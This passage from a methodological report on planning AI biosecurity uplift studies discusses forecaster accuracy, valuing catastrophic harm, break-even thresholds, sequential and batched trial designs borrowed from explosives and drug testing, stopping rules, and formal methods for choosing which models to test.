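These calculations start from a belief about the crossing score. Before any anchor studies exist, that belief has to come from people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such judgement on the Active Site trial with a survey of 77 people: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

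Their median forecast of success with AI was 27%, but the actual rate was 5.2% (4 of 77 people). Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters predicted 16%, and even that error is too large to attribute to chance, because a true rate of 16% would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people less than one time in 200.

The survey also asked how likely a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage would be in 2028, given different trial results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a repeat trial, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and the internet-only group was still at 5%, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. Interpolating between the first two estimates gives a risk of about 0.6% at the invented threshold of 20% success, double the risk at 5%.

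Estimates like these are useful for choosing a study because they connect a trial result to the harm people care about and indicate which results would change anyone's mind. When 65 of the forecasters learned the real result, 30 left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a policymaker whose decision depended on overall outbreak risk, a null result like this one would rarely have made a difference, though a large positive result might have.

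The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. The forecast for 2030 was 11%. The narrow spread for 2026 shows how much forecasters disagreed with one another, not how wrong they might be as a group. They had also seen each other's earlier predictions, which could make them agree more without making them more accurate. Someone who mistook the spread for the real uncertainty would see almost no chance of reaching 20%, and so no reason to run the trial.

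The earlier miss gives a rough idea of how much wider the uncertainty should be. In log-odds, 27% and 5.2% differ by 1.9. If errors of that size are typical, a median forecast of 7% leaves a 26% chance that the true rate is above 20%. If knowing the 2025 result halves the typical error, the chance is still about 10%, almost exactly the break-even point in the release decision. Perfect information would be worth 0.74 units in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so a trial that seems pointless based on the raw forecasts becomes one of the most valuable. One miss is very weak evidence of the typical error, but using it is better than assuming no error.

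Forecasters sometimes expect too little from AI, so it would also be a mistake to correct for the miss by always lowering their estimates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, most of whom thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Forecasters thus underestimated AI on the benchmark but overestimated it on the laboratory work. These surveys give little reason to trust anyone's guess about how the two are linked, which is what an anchor study measures.

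The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI then did so, yet the later panel's median was still 0.3%. The panels had different members, and the later one may have put more faith in safeguards. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that people will change their estimates as they said they would. They should repeat the calculation with several beliefs, including some that the forecasters considered unlikely. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, which is also a specific reason to expect more than 7%.

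### Can anyone price a catastrophe?

Everything so far relies on a ratio between the harm from a missed danger and the harm from a needless restriction. A critic could object that nobody can quantify the harm from an engineered epidemic, and that a calculation built on an invented number only makes a guess look scientific.

Treating the loss from a catastrophe as infinite doesn't solve the problem. A developer can always restrict a model, so a study of that model can't be worth more than the loss from restricting it needlessly. As the assumed loss from a catastrophe rises, the break-even chance falls towards zero. The developer then restricts every model, and no real trial can provide enough reassurance to change that.

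One better approach is to use a range of dollar values for the harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the harm if AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza in a randomised trial, and helps produce satisfactory attack plans in a second study. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That means 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

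The forecasters' answers imply a similar number of deaths. At Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a rise in outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. This agreement is partly luck, because the two sources cover different abilities and Righetti counts only lone attackers.

If withholding a safe model for a year costs $1 billion, Righetti's range implies cost ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000. With the same belief about the crossing score, the best models to test then score about 49, 41 and 35, so a hundredfold uncertainty in the ratio moves the best score by about 14 points. A perfect study of a model scoring 50 would be worth about 0.9 units at all three ratios, so a funder could choose that model without settling on a ratio. The ratio matters more for a real trial. With a standard error of 4 points, a trial at 50 is worth about 0.5 units at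 a ratio of 10 but only 0.2 at a ratio of 100, because a good result is less likely to clear the model. The score of 35 depends on a one-in-a-thousand chance in the tail of the distribution, which nobody can estimate reliably.

*Break-even analysis* finds how costly a missed danger would have to be to change a decision, so no one has to estimate its actual cost. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, restricting it is right whenever a missed danger would cost more than four times as much as a needless restriction. People who can't agree on the cost of an epidemic may easily agree that it exceeds that threshold. The same method applies to the study itself. Suppose a developer would otherwise release a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a trial costs $1.9 million, as Active Site's did. If the trial gave a certain answer, it would pay for itself as long as a missed danger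 cost more than $190 million, about a fiftieth of Righetti's lowest figure. A real trial could miss the danger, so its break-even figure would be higher.

Regulators can also set a fixed tolerance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes risk in terms of likelihood and severity, and recommends thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most developers instead rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level. A developer could combine the two approaches by releasing a model only if the chance that it is over the capability threshold is below 1%.

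Such a tolerance still implies a judgement about how bad each error is, since 1% is the break-even chance when a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a delay. But it gives evaluators a number they can plan a study around. In Kaur's example, a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify going ahead, a clean result must then be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, that takes 915 independent prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are a tenth as high, it takes 9,204.

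The same arithmetic works for an uplift trial. If users of a dangerous model succeed 20% of the time and users of a safe one 5%, then 27 failures out of 27 attempts are about 100 times as likely with the safe model. But users of a safe model would fail all 27 attempts only about a quarter of the time, so a strict tolerance often requires a larger trial that allows for some successes.

People may also choose tolerances that contradict their own values. In the studies reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors said they wouldn't treat a patient for tuberculosis unless the chance of disease was at least 20% to 50%. The threshold calculated from the harms and benefits of treatment was 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors felt worse about harm they caused by treating than about harm they allowed by not treating. A developer could similarly give too much weight to the visible harm of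 blocking a release. A tolerance of 20% implies that a missed danger is only four times as bad as a needless restriction, and a developer should check that it believes this before adopting that tolerance.

### Studies meant to describe

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, would rather use uplift studies to record in detail what people do at each stage of a task, including which mistakes they make and how they respond to bad advice. They reject the idea that these studies should serve a yes-or-no decision because, they write, regulators and designers are not currently in a "go/no-go" situation. They also argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and outcomes are too hard to measure.

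Observations from the study are a good argument for this. In an early version, the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Their confusion suggested a possible safeguard that would not have been apparent from a success rate alone, which was to have models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

But choosing a safeguard is also a decision, so a description that shows a developer which of several safeguards would work has value in the sense used here, even if it doesn't change the release decision. The value of information also applies when the goal is only to estimate something. Jackson and colleagues treat an estimate as a decision about which number to report, and value a study by the expected reduction in that number's variance. An institute that publishes a curve for others to use, but makes no release decisions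 itself, could choose its studies this way.

Some developers do use trials to make yes-or-no judgements, as Anthropic did when it fixed an acceptable level of uplift before testing Opus 4. Descriptive studies also need enough participants. If two people in a group of five make the same mistake, nobody can tell whether it is common. As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest an AI group of about 100 people if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. If 1% of people succeed, a group that size has a 63% chance of including at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

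They also recommend running one or more large studies to find out exactly which steps AI helps with, then building a benchmark around those steps that evaluators can run on every later model. Such a benchmark might predict uplift better than a general biology test, which would reduce scatter and make every anchor study more informative. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial was possible only because the researchers had kept participants' conversations and notebooks. Keeping such records costs little once people are in the laboratory, so a funder can choose which model to study based on how much the result would inform decisions, and still collect details of where AI helps.

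## After each result, where should the next study go?

The best place for a study depends on what evaluators already believe about the crossing score, and every result changes that belief. In a *sequential design*, evaluators choose each study only after seeing the earlier results. Researchers who test explosives, new drugs and slow computer simulations have developed rules for this, because they also have to find thresholds with few, expensive observations.

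The observations these rules use are often much smaller than a trial. A laboratory that tests a sample of explosive sees either an explosion or nothing, which is like seeing one participant succeed or fail. A rule that needs 30 observations could therefore require 30 participants or 30 whole trials, depending on whether evaluators can learn one participant's result before the next one starts.

### Stepping up and down

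The *up-and-down rule*, which dates from the 1940s, uses a fixed series of test levels. If a sample explodes, the next test is one step weaker; otherwise it is one step stronger. Applied to uplift, the rule would give each new participant a slightly weaker model after a success and a slightly stronger one after a failure. The tests soon cluster near the level at which half of them succeed.

Stepping assumes only that success becomes more likely at higher levels, although laboratories usually fit an S-shaped curve to the results afterwards. Christensen and Novik (2026) report in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* that NATO's standard for friction tests uses 30 trials.

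Evaluators looking for the score at which 20% succeed can use a *biased-coin* version. They step down after every success. After each failure, they step up with a probability of one quarter and otherwise stay at the same score. At the score where 20% succeed, the chance of stepping down is 20% and the chance of stepping up is a quarter of 80%, also 20%, so the sequence doesn't tend to drift away. For any target rate *p* below 50%, the chance of stepping up after a failure is p/(1 − p).

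In Christensen and Novik's simulations, the biased-coin rule gave good estimates after 30 tests, but its 90% confidence intervals often missed the true value. They recommend about 100 tests for a reliable interval.

### Shrinking the steps

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a rule, now called *stochastic approximation*, in which the size of each step depends on how far the last result was from the target:

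**sₙ₊₁ = sₙ − aₙ(yₙ − T)**

Here *sₙ* is the score studied, *yₙ* the result and *T* the decision threshold. The multipliers *aₙ* must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the sequence can reach the crossing from any starting point, and quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that chance errors die out. Multipliers proportional to 1/n meet both conditions.

The straight line in the invented example rises half a point per score point, so a good choice is aₙ = 1/(0.5n). Suppose the first trial uses a model scoring 60 and measures a rise of 21 points, 6 above the threshold. The second trial should use a model scoring 60 − 6/0.5, or 48. If that trial measures a rise of 13 points, 2 below the threshold, the third should use a model scoring 48 + 2/(0.5 × 2), or 50.

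With these multipliers, the rule averages the crossing scores that each trial implies, here 48 and 52. If each trial has a standard error of 8 points, the average has a standard error of 16/√n score points, or 8 after four trials, which is no better than running all four at 60 with a known slope.

The method is attractive because it needs no formula for the curve. Christensen (2024) explains in *Revisiting the Langlie procedure* that the sequence eventually settles on the target whatever the curve's shape. He proves that the Langlie procedure, a popular alternative in weapons testing, never settles, because it keeps making occasional jumps towards the ends of its range. Its users have to fit a curve and rely on having chosen the right one. But eventual convergence guarantees little with only four or six trials, and evaluators should fit a curve to all the results anyway.

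### The Neyer test

Barry Neyer's test, published in 1994, starts by looking for the part of the curve where outcomes are mixed. It assumes an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution and asks the experimenter to guess a range for the 50% point and how spread out the curve is. Neyer, in *Comparison of the Neyer D-Optimal and 3pod Sensitivity Test Designs*, describes these steps:

1. Test the middle of the guessed range. If the sample fails, try higher levels, with ever larger jumps, until one succeeds. If it succeeds, do the reverse.
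2. Keep testing halfway between the highest failure and the lowest success until the gap is no wider than the guessed spread.
3. Test on either side of the gap until the outcomes *overlap*, meaning that some sample fails at a higher level than one that succeeded. If they still don't overlap, reduce the guessed spread by a fifth and try again.
4. Fit the curve and choose each new level to add as much information as possible about its position and slope.

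Until successes and failures overlap, a curve that jumps from 0% to 100% fits the data perfectly, so the slope has no finite estimate. Once they overlap, the test mostly uses levels near 13% and 87% success, the D-optimal points for this curve.

Neyer simulated tests with up to about 30 samples. A related three-phase method adds a final search for one chosen success rate. *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020) gives a simulated example that used 10 trials to find and widen the overlap, 6 to improve the fitted curve and 15 to look for the level with 90% success. The final recommendation was 12.7, but the true 90% level was 14.8, based on the simulation's mean of 11 and standard deviation of 3. One run proves little about the method, but it shows that an estimate from 31 yes-or-no results can be off by 2.1.

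An uplift trial with dozens of participants usually produces some successes and some failures, so evaluators can often skip the early steps and go straight to fitting the curve. The early steps become useful when no participant succeeds. If that happens with a model scoring 30, the next trial should use a much stronger model, not one scoring 35.

### Continual reassessment

Cancer researchers often look for the dose at which a set share of patients have serious side effects. In the *continual reassessment method*, they guess the rate of these side effects at each dose, treat a few patients, update all the guesses with Bayes' theorem, and give the next patients the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

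*A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* describes a leukaemia trial with a target side-effect rate of 33%. The starting guesses for its five doses were 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%, and patients entered in groups of three. The method fits one curve to all the doses, so side effects at one dose also raise the estimates for the others. This makes good use of few patients, but the estimates depend on the assumed curve and, early on, on the starting guesses.

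These trials are small and can pick the wrong dose. *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* planned for up to 24 participants and seven doses. *Re-evaluating previous dose and allowing increasing recovery (REPAIR)* sets the sample size at six patients per dose level, or 48 patients for eight levels, for a version of the method that accounts for when side effects occur. *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials*, which combines Bayesian updating with stochastic approximation, reports picking the correct dose about 60% of the time with 30 participants.

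Evaluators could borrow the method by guessing a success rate for each available model. The first trial can then test whichever model would be most informative. Drug trials start at a low dose and work upwards to protect patients, but participants in an uplift trial are in no more danger from a strong model than from a weak one.

### Finding a contour

Engineers using simulations that may take days to run often want to know which inputs push the output over a threshold. This problem is called *level-set estimation*, and the boundary between the inputs that do and those that don't is a *contour*. With one benchmark as the input, the contour is the score at which the output crosses the threshold. With two benchmarks, it is a line, because a model could reach the threshold through many combinations of scores, and finding a line takes more studies than finding a point.

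The usual tool is a *Gaussian process*, a flexible curve with an error band that widens away from the data. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, but not that the curve is straight or S-shaped. *Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (Shahrokhian, Deng and Lin, 2025) describes the standard loop, in which you run a small initial set of experiments, fit the curve, choose the input that scores best on some criterion, run an experiment there, and refit.

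One well-known criterion, explained in Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, gives a possible result *y* at input *x* this much credit:

**I(x) = ε² − min{(y − T)², ε²}, with ε = 1.96 × the standard error at x**

A possible result scores above zero only if it falls within ε of the threshold, and the score can be higher where the standard error is large. The next run goes where the score, averaged over the possible results, is highest. Bingham and colleagues apply this criterion to a model of volcanic flows to find the conditions under which the flow reaches a height of one metre at a critical place. After 32 initial runs, the next point chosen was close to the estimated one-metre contour, and its standard error was still large.

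Most of these methods were developed for simulations that give the same answer every time. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, prove how many evaluations repeated bisection needs when each answer is exact. On a benchmark range from 20 to 100, six exact studies would narrow the crossing score to an interval 1.25 points wide, but uplift trials are far from exact.

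*Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2020) adapts the methods to noisy results. One of its options forces the curve to rise throughout, which would suit anchor studies because it limits how much a single odd result can bend the curve.

### Working through one update

Suppose the crossing score has a 25% chance of being 50, a 50% chance of being 60 and a 25% chance of being 70. Evaluators test a model scoring 60, and the result is "over the threshold" if the measured rise is above 15 points. The trial is noisy, so that result has a 90% chance if the crossing score is 50, a 50% chance if it is 60 and a 10% chance if it is 70. These chances correspond to a standard error of about 4 points, which requires roughly 128 people per group.

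Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting chance by the chance of the result, then divides by the total.

| Crossing score | Chance before | Chance of "over" | Product | Chance after "over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 45% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 70 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% | 100% |

The average crossing score falls from 60 to 56, and a score of 70 is nearly ruled out. A result of "below" would instead have raised the average to 64 and nearly ruled out a score of 50. Either way, the variance of the crossing score falls from 50 to 34.

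The evaluators would have learned less from a first study at a score of 50. Its chances of "over" are 50%, 10% and 0.6%, so it has an 82% chance of coming out "below". The evaluators would then put the chances at 15%, 55% and 30%, close to their starting estimates. They would learn much more from an "over", but that result is unlikely, and the average variance left after the study is about 40.

Suppose the study at 60 comes out "over". The table compares three places for the next study. For a model scoring 55, the chances of "over" should be about 74%, 26% and 3%.

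| Score of next model | Chance of "over" | Average variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 27.4 |
| 55 | 46% | 25.5 |
| 60 | 66% | 25.8 |

The best choice is a model that scores 55, close to the new average of 56. If no such model exists, another study at 60 is better than one at 50, where an up-and-down rule with 10-point steps would place the next study. A second study at 60, like any replicate, should use a different model with the same score.

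Sorting results into "over" and "below" also discards information, so evaluators should update on the measured rise itself. With a standard error of 4 points, a measured rise of 20 changes the chances to 51%, 47% and 2%. A rise of 16 also counts as "over", but it changes them to 21%, 68% and 11%, which makes a crossing score of 50 slightly less likely than it was before the study.

How far a result moves the evaluators' beliefs also depends on the size of the trial. With 32 people per group, the standard error is about 8 points and the chances of "over" at 60 are 73%, 50% and 27%. An "over" then moves their beliefs only as far as 37%, 50% and 13%.

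### Looking only one study ahead

The table shows which study would be best if it were the last one. This *one-step look-ahead* is the standard approach to level sets because planning several studies ahead means working through every possible sequence of results. Lyu and colleagues call it "myopic", which is partly fair.

One-step look-ahead can stop too early, for example. In the earlier release decision, the break-even chance of danger was 10%. If a model has a 40% chance of being dangerous and a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, one clean result lowers the chance of danger to 14%, which is still too high for a release. One-step look-ahead therefore assigns the study no value. But two clean results lower the chance of danger to 4%, and there is a 40% chance of getting both, so the two studies together save an expected 0.24 times the cost of a needless restriction.

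Looking one step ahead also ignores which models will still be available later. If a developer is about to retire a model scoring 50, it may be better to test that model now and one scoring 60 later, even though testing the one scoring 60 would be more informative today.

Most rules place the next study close to the estimated crossing because that is where evaluators are least sure which side of the threshold a model is on. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) point out in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* that this uncertainty can have two different causes. There may be little data nearby, which another study would fix. Or the true value may be almost exactly at the threshold, in which case a simple rule will keep returning to the same point and neglect all the others. Their rule sets a margin around the threshold and gives a point low priority once its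 value is very likely to be inside the margin.

Another reason to keep some studies away from the estimated crossing is that the fitted curve's standard errors can be far too small. Bingham and colleagues also looked for the best position for a tidal turbine. After 20 runs, their fitted model predicted 123.5 megawatts at a new position, with a standard error of 5.7. The simulation gave 159.7, more than six standard errors higher. The earlier runs had all been in flatter areas. Anchor studies of weak models could similarly lead us to underestimate the error in predictions for strong ones.

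The exact rule for choosing the next study may not matter much. Ishibashi and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the next point, including their own, and none did clearly better on the test functions than *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the point with the largest predictive variance and ignores the threshold. Those tests allowed many more observations than anyone will get from uplift trials, so they can't show which rule is best for six studies, but they give evaluators little reason to spend months refining one.

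### When to stop

Shahrokhian and colleagues mention that studies commonly stop when the budget has run out or when new observations barely improve the predictions. Stopping as soon as a result looks reassuring is dangerous. If the true crossing score is 50, each study at 60 in the worked example still has a 10% chance of coming out "below". Someone who ran up to three such studies and stopped at the first "below" would get one 27% of the time.

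Safety testers have made a similar mistake with explosives. The United Nations' recommended friction test lowers the load until six samples in a row fail to react, then takes the lowest load that produced a reaction as the material's limit. Christensen and Novik show that this limit depends on which loads the tester uses. In simulations of a single material, the test classified it as sensitive 77% of the time with the standard loads and 88% with all the intermediate ones.

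On a real explosive, the two versions gave results of 80 newtons and 48 newtons, which put it in different classes. An evaluator who tested weaker and weaker models until a trial found no successes would have the same problem, because the answer would depend on which models happened to exist.

Ishibashi and colleagues offer a stopping rule with a guarantee. For each candidate point, their method calculates the chance that the value is over the threshold, the chance that it is under and the chance that it lies outside the margin. It takes the smallest of the three and adds these up over all candidates. The search stops when

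**sum of the smallest chances ≤ 1 − δ**

With δ at 0.99, there is then at least a 99% chance that every point labelled "over" or "under" is labelled correctly and that every point labelled "too close to call" lies within the margin. The proof works because the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances of each mistake.

Their experiments on test functions began with five random points out of 400 candidates. To see what the guarantee would mean for anchor studies, suppose nine models score 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Suppose also that the curve is a straight line with a known slope of 0.5, there is no scatter, and the estimated crossing is 60. The table shows how wide the margin has to be before evaluators can stop under the rule.

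| Studies so far | Standard error of crossing score | Margin needed on each side of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Three, 128 people per group | 4.6 | 11 points |
| Six, 128 people per group | 3.3 | 4.3 points |
| Six, 32 people per group | 6.5 | 14 points |

With six large trials the guarantee is useful, because "too close to call" then covers only rises of about 11 to 19 points. But they need about 1,500 people, ten times as many as the Active Site trial. With six small trials the guarantee still holds, but it is useless because a model that raises success by 2 points and one that raises it by 28 could both be too close to call.

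Real conditions are worse. With a scatter of 5 points, an untested model scoring 70 has a 16% chance of being under the threshold even if evaluators know the curve perfectly. Studying other models can't bring the sum below 1%, however many studies are run, unless the margin is very wide. The guarantee also assumes that the fitted curve's probabilities are correct. Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimated the noise and the smoothness of the curve after every observation, but three to six results are far too few for that.

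With so few studies, it makes more sense to stop when no affordable next study, or pair of studies, could change a decision someone has to make. Evaluators can calculate this under several starting beliefs and continue if another study is still worthwhile under any reasonable one.

### One at a time or in batches?

If each trial takes six months, running six in sequence takes three years, by which time the strongest models may be far beyond the range under study. Running them in two batches of three takes one year, but then the result of one study can't guide where to place the others in its batch.

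In the worked example, waiting for the first result before placing the second study helps very little. Running two studies at 60 simultaneously leaves an average variance of 25.8, while waiting leaves 25.5, an improvement of about 1% for a six-month delay. Adding the second study matters much more than placing it perfectly, because the starting belief was already fairly narrow and each result is noisy.

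Drug-trial research supports the same conclusion. *Two-dimensional calibration-free odds design for phase I drug-combination trials* simulated trials with 60 patients in groups of one, two or three, and found that group size made no significant difference to how often the trials chose the correct dose. However, even groups of three allowed 19 adjustments, whereas six anchor studies in groups of three allow only one.

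Waiting for results before placing more studies is more valuable when evaluators know very little at the start. With exact results and a range from 20 to 100, six evenly spaced studies in one batch would leave an interval 11.4 points wide, two batches of three would leave 5 points, and six studies run one at a time would leave 1.25. Splitting one batch into two cuts the interval by more than half. Noise would shrink all these gains, but the first chance to adjust would probably still be the most valuable.

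When the outcome is success or failure, a second batch also protects against a bad first guess. On the S-shaped curve, the two-score design was only 18% efficient if the true curve was twice as steep as expected and 20 points higher. If half the participants are in a second batch and the first results are good enough to place it well, overall efficiency is at least the average of 18% and 100%, or 59%. If the original guess was right, the second batch can repeat the first, and the only loss is time.

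Nobody seems to have tested how best to split three to six noisy studies, so any ratio has to rest on indirect evidence. Bingham and colleagues use a rule of thumb of ten initial runs per input, which would exceed the whole budget even for a single benchmark. Roediger's example used 10 of its 31 trials for the opening search. In the calculation with exact results, an even split is best, but splits of two and four or four and two leave 5.3 points instead of 5, so the choice makes little difference.

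Noise is a reason to make the first batch somewhat larger, because researchers need its estimate of the slope to decide where to place the second. Suppose each trial has 32 people per group and there is no scatter. Three trials, at scores of 40, 60 and 80, would estimate the slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.28, which is too large to reliably distinguish the slope from zero. Four trials, two at 40 and two at 80, would reduce the standard error to 0.20. With 128 people per group, three trials are enough, since the standard error is 0.14.

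For a budget of six studies, a sensible plan is therefore to run four small trials or three large ones first, spread across the plausible range, and decide on the rest afterwards. Most of the later studies should test new models that score within about 10 points of the updated estimate of the crossing score. If three studies remain, one could go where the curve is still most uncertain, which will often be the high end, where the next models will be. With a budget of only three studies, evaluators should usually run them all at once, unless they fear that the first would hit the floor.

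Evaluators can also adjust within a single trial if the task takes hours instead of weeks. They could recruit people in waves, start with equal groups on several models, and assign later participants mainly to the models near the threshold. The waves can differ in size, and *A dose-finding design for phase I clinical trials* recommends small waves when recruitment is slow and larger ones when it is fast. As in a continuous trial, each wave needs its own internet-only participants.

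## Does formal design beat choosing models by hand?

The case for formal design has so far rested on theory, invented numbers and experience in other fields. To test formal design on AI models, researchers need results for every model in a pool, so that they can hide most of the results and check how well those from a few chosen models predict the rest. Nobody has that many uplift trials, but several teams have run such tests on ordinary benchmarks and on training runs.

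### Twelve models out of 47

The idea of choosing language models this way seems to start with Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. To predict how models would do on hard tests, they collected standard test scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families (one developer's models of different sizes). The scores mostly rose and fell together, so three combined measures captured about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly an overall average and captured nearly 80%.

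Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves relating these measures to results on harder tests. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted stronger models' results well, including GPT-4's scores on two sets of agent tasks. An anchor curve works the same way, but it predicts the result of a high-fidelity study instead of a harder test.

Running each new test on dozens of models is expensive, so they looked for a small set that would do almost as well. They choose the set *M* that minimises

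**Tr(XᵀX(X_MᵀX_M)⁻¹)**

*X* is a table with a row for each candidate model and a column for each measure, and *X_M* keeps only the rows of the chosen models. If each result has variance *σ²*, the prediction for a model with row *x* has variance *σ²x(X_MᵀX_M)⁻¹xᵀ*. Summing this over all the candidates gives *σ²* times the formula, where *Tr*, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the V-optimality criterion, applied to the models that exist.

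Suppose five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the budget covers two studies, and the curve is a straight line. Measuring the scores from 60 in steps of 20 gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each row of *X* holds a 1, for the line's height, and one of these numbers, for its slope. *XᵀX* then has 5 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the models scoring 20 and 100, *X_MᵀX_M* has 2 and 8 on its diagonal, so the formula gives 5/2 + 10/8, or 3.75. The last column of the table assumes each study has a standard error of 8 points.

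| Models studied | Value of the formula | Typical standard error of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 100 | 3.75 | 6.9 points |
| 20 and 80 | 5 | 8.0 points |
| 40 and 80 | 7.5 | 9.8 points |
| 60 and 100 | 10 | 11.3 points |
| 80 and 100 | 45 | 24.0 points |

The average over all ten possible pairs is about 18, almost five times the best value, so the formula easily beats picking a pair at random. But anyone who knows that the models should be far apart would choose 20 and 100 without the formula.

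The best choice of models is harder to see when there are several measures. Suppose models A, B and C score 40, 60 and 80 on both planning and troubleshooting, while D scores 50 on planning and 70 on troubleshooting. A regression on A, B and C can't separate the effects of the two abilities, even though the three look like a sensible spread, because each model's two scores are equal and *X_MᵀX_M* therefore has no inverse. Replacing B with D makes the matrix invertible, so the two effects can be estimated separately.

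The formula doesn't use study outcomes, so evaluators can apply it before running any study. It assumes a straight-line relationship with equal errors, but the curves Ruan and colleagues fit are S-shaped. It therefore treats a study at the curve's floor as just as informative as one on the steep part.

They tested the method on maths word problems with three ways of prompting, using 47 weaker models to predict 30 stronger ones. To keep the sets easy to interpret, they included or excluded whole model families, which left at most about two million combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. Twelve models chosen this way predicted the stronger models about as well as all 47 did, and much better than random sets of the same size. The lists they recommend to other researchers are only partly chosen by the formula, because they always include the widely used Llama 2 family.

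### Choosing models under a budget

Ruan and colleagues limit the number of models but treat every model as equally expensive to test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) take cost into account in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimate the benchmark score developers can expect to reach after refining a model, given the computing power used for its initial training. They fit an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, the level that only 2% of models trained with that much computing power exceed. Their data cover about 7,000 models and six benchmarks.

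Their selection method has three steps:

1. Start with up to four models, at the two ends of the range and near the steepest part of the expected curve, and fit a first curve.
2. For each remaining model, calculate how much it would reduce the curve's average variance. Add a bonus if few chosen models are in the same part of the range, and divide by the model's size, which stands in for the cost of testing it.
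3. Add the model with the highest value, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of models in each part of the range. A second model in one part adds about 0.69 to the logarithm, but an eleventh adds only 0.10. This keeps the method from concentrating models at the few points that would matter most if the assumed curve were exactly right.

The study fitted curves to models from one period and used them to predict results for models from the next. The prediction error fell quickly as the testing budget grew, then levelled off once the budget reached between 20% and 50% of the cost of testing every model. On two of the benchmarks, 5% was enough.

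These percentages measure cost, and a model with 7 billion parameters counts as a tenth of the cost of one with 70 billion, so 20% of the cost could cover far more than 20% of the models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compare their results with the full data instead of with a random or hand-picked set of the same cost, so they show that a small sample can be enough, but not that their formula is the reason.

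### Choosing training runs one at a time

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the more demanding comparison. Before training a large model, developers train many small ones and fit a curve to predict how the large one will perform. These pilot runs can cost millions of dollars. The paper's method, SL², takes a list of possible runs with their costs and picks runs one at a time to predict results in a *target region* of runs too expensive to explore.

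At each step, SL² calculates how much each possible run should reduce the average squared error in the target region, then divides that reduction by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4. The same calculation works for trials. Suppose evaluators have run trials on models scoring 40, 50 and 60, each giving an uplift estimate with a standard error of 8 points, and want to predict uplift at a score of 80. If uplift is linear in score, the prediction's standard error is 17.6 points. A fourth trial at 50 would reduce it only to 17.4, while one at 60 would reduce it to 13.9 and one at 70 to 9.8.

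Measured by variance, the trial at 60 has a value of 117 and the trial at 70 has a value of 213. If the trial at 70 cost ten times as much, SL² would divide its value by about 2.5, giving 85, and select the trial at 60 instead.

SL² also accounts for the fact that several quite different curves may fit the results so far. For example, one might level off before the target region while another keeps rising. SL² looks for such curves by refitting from many starting points, then scores runs higher if their results would help distinguish between the curves.

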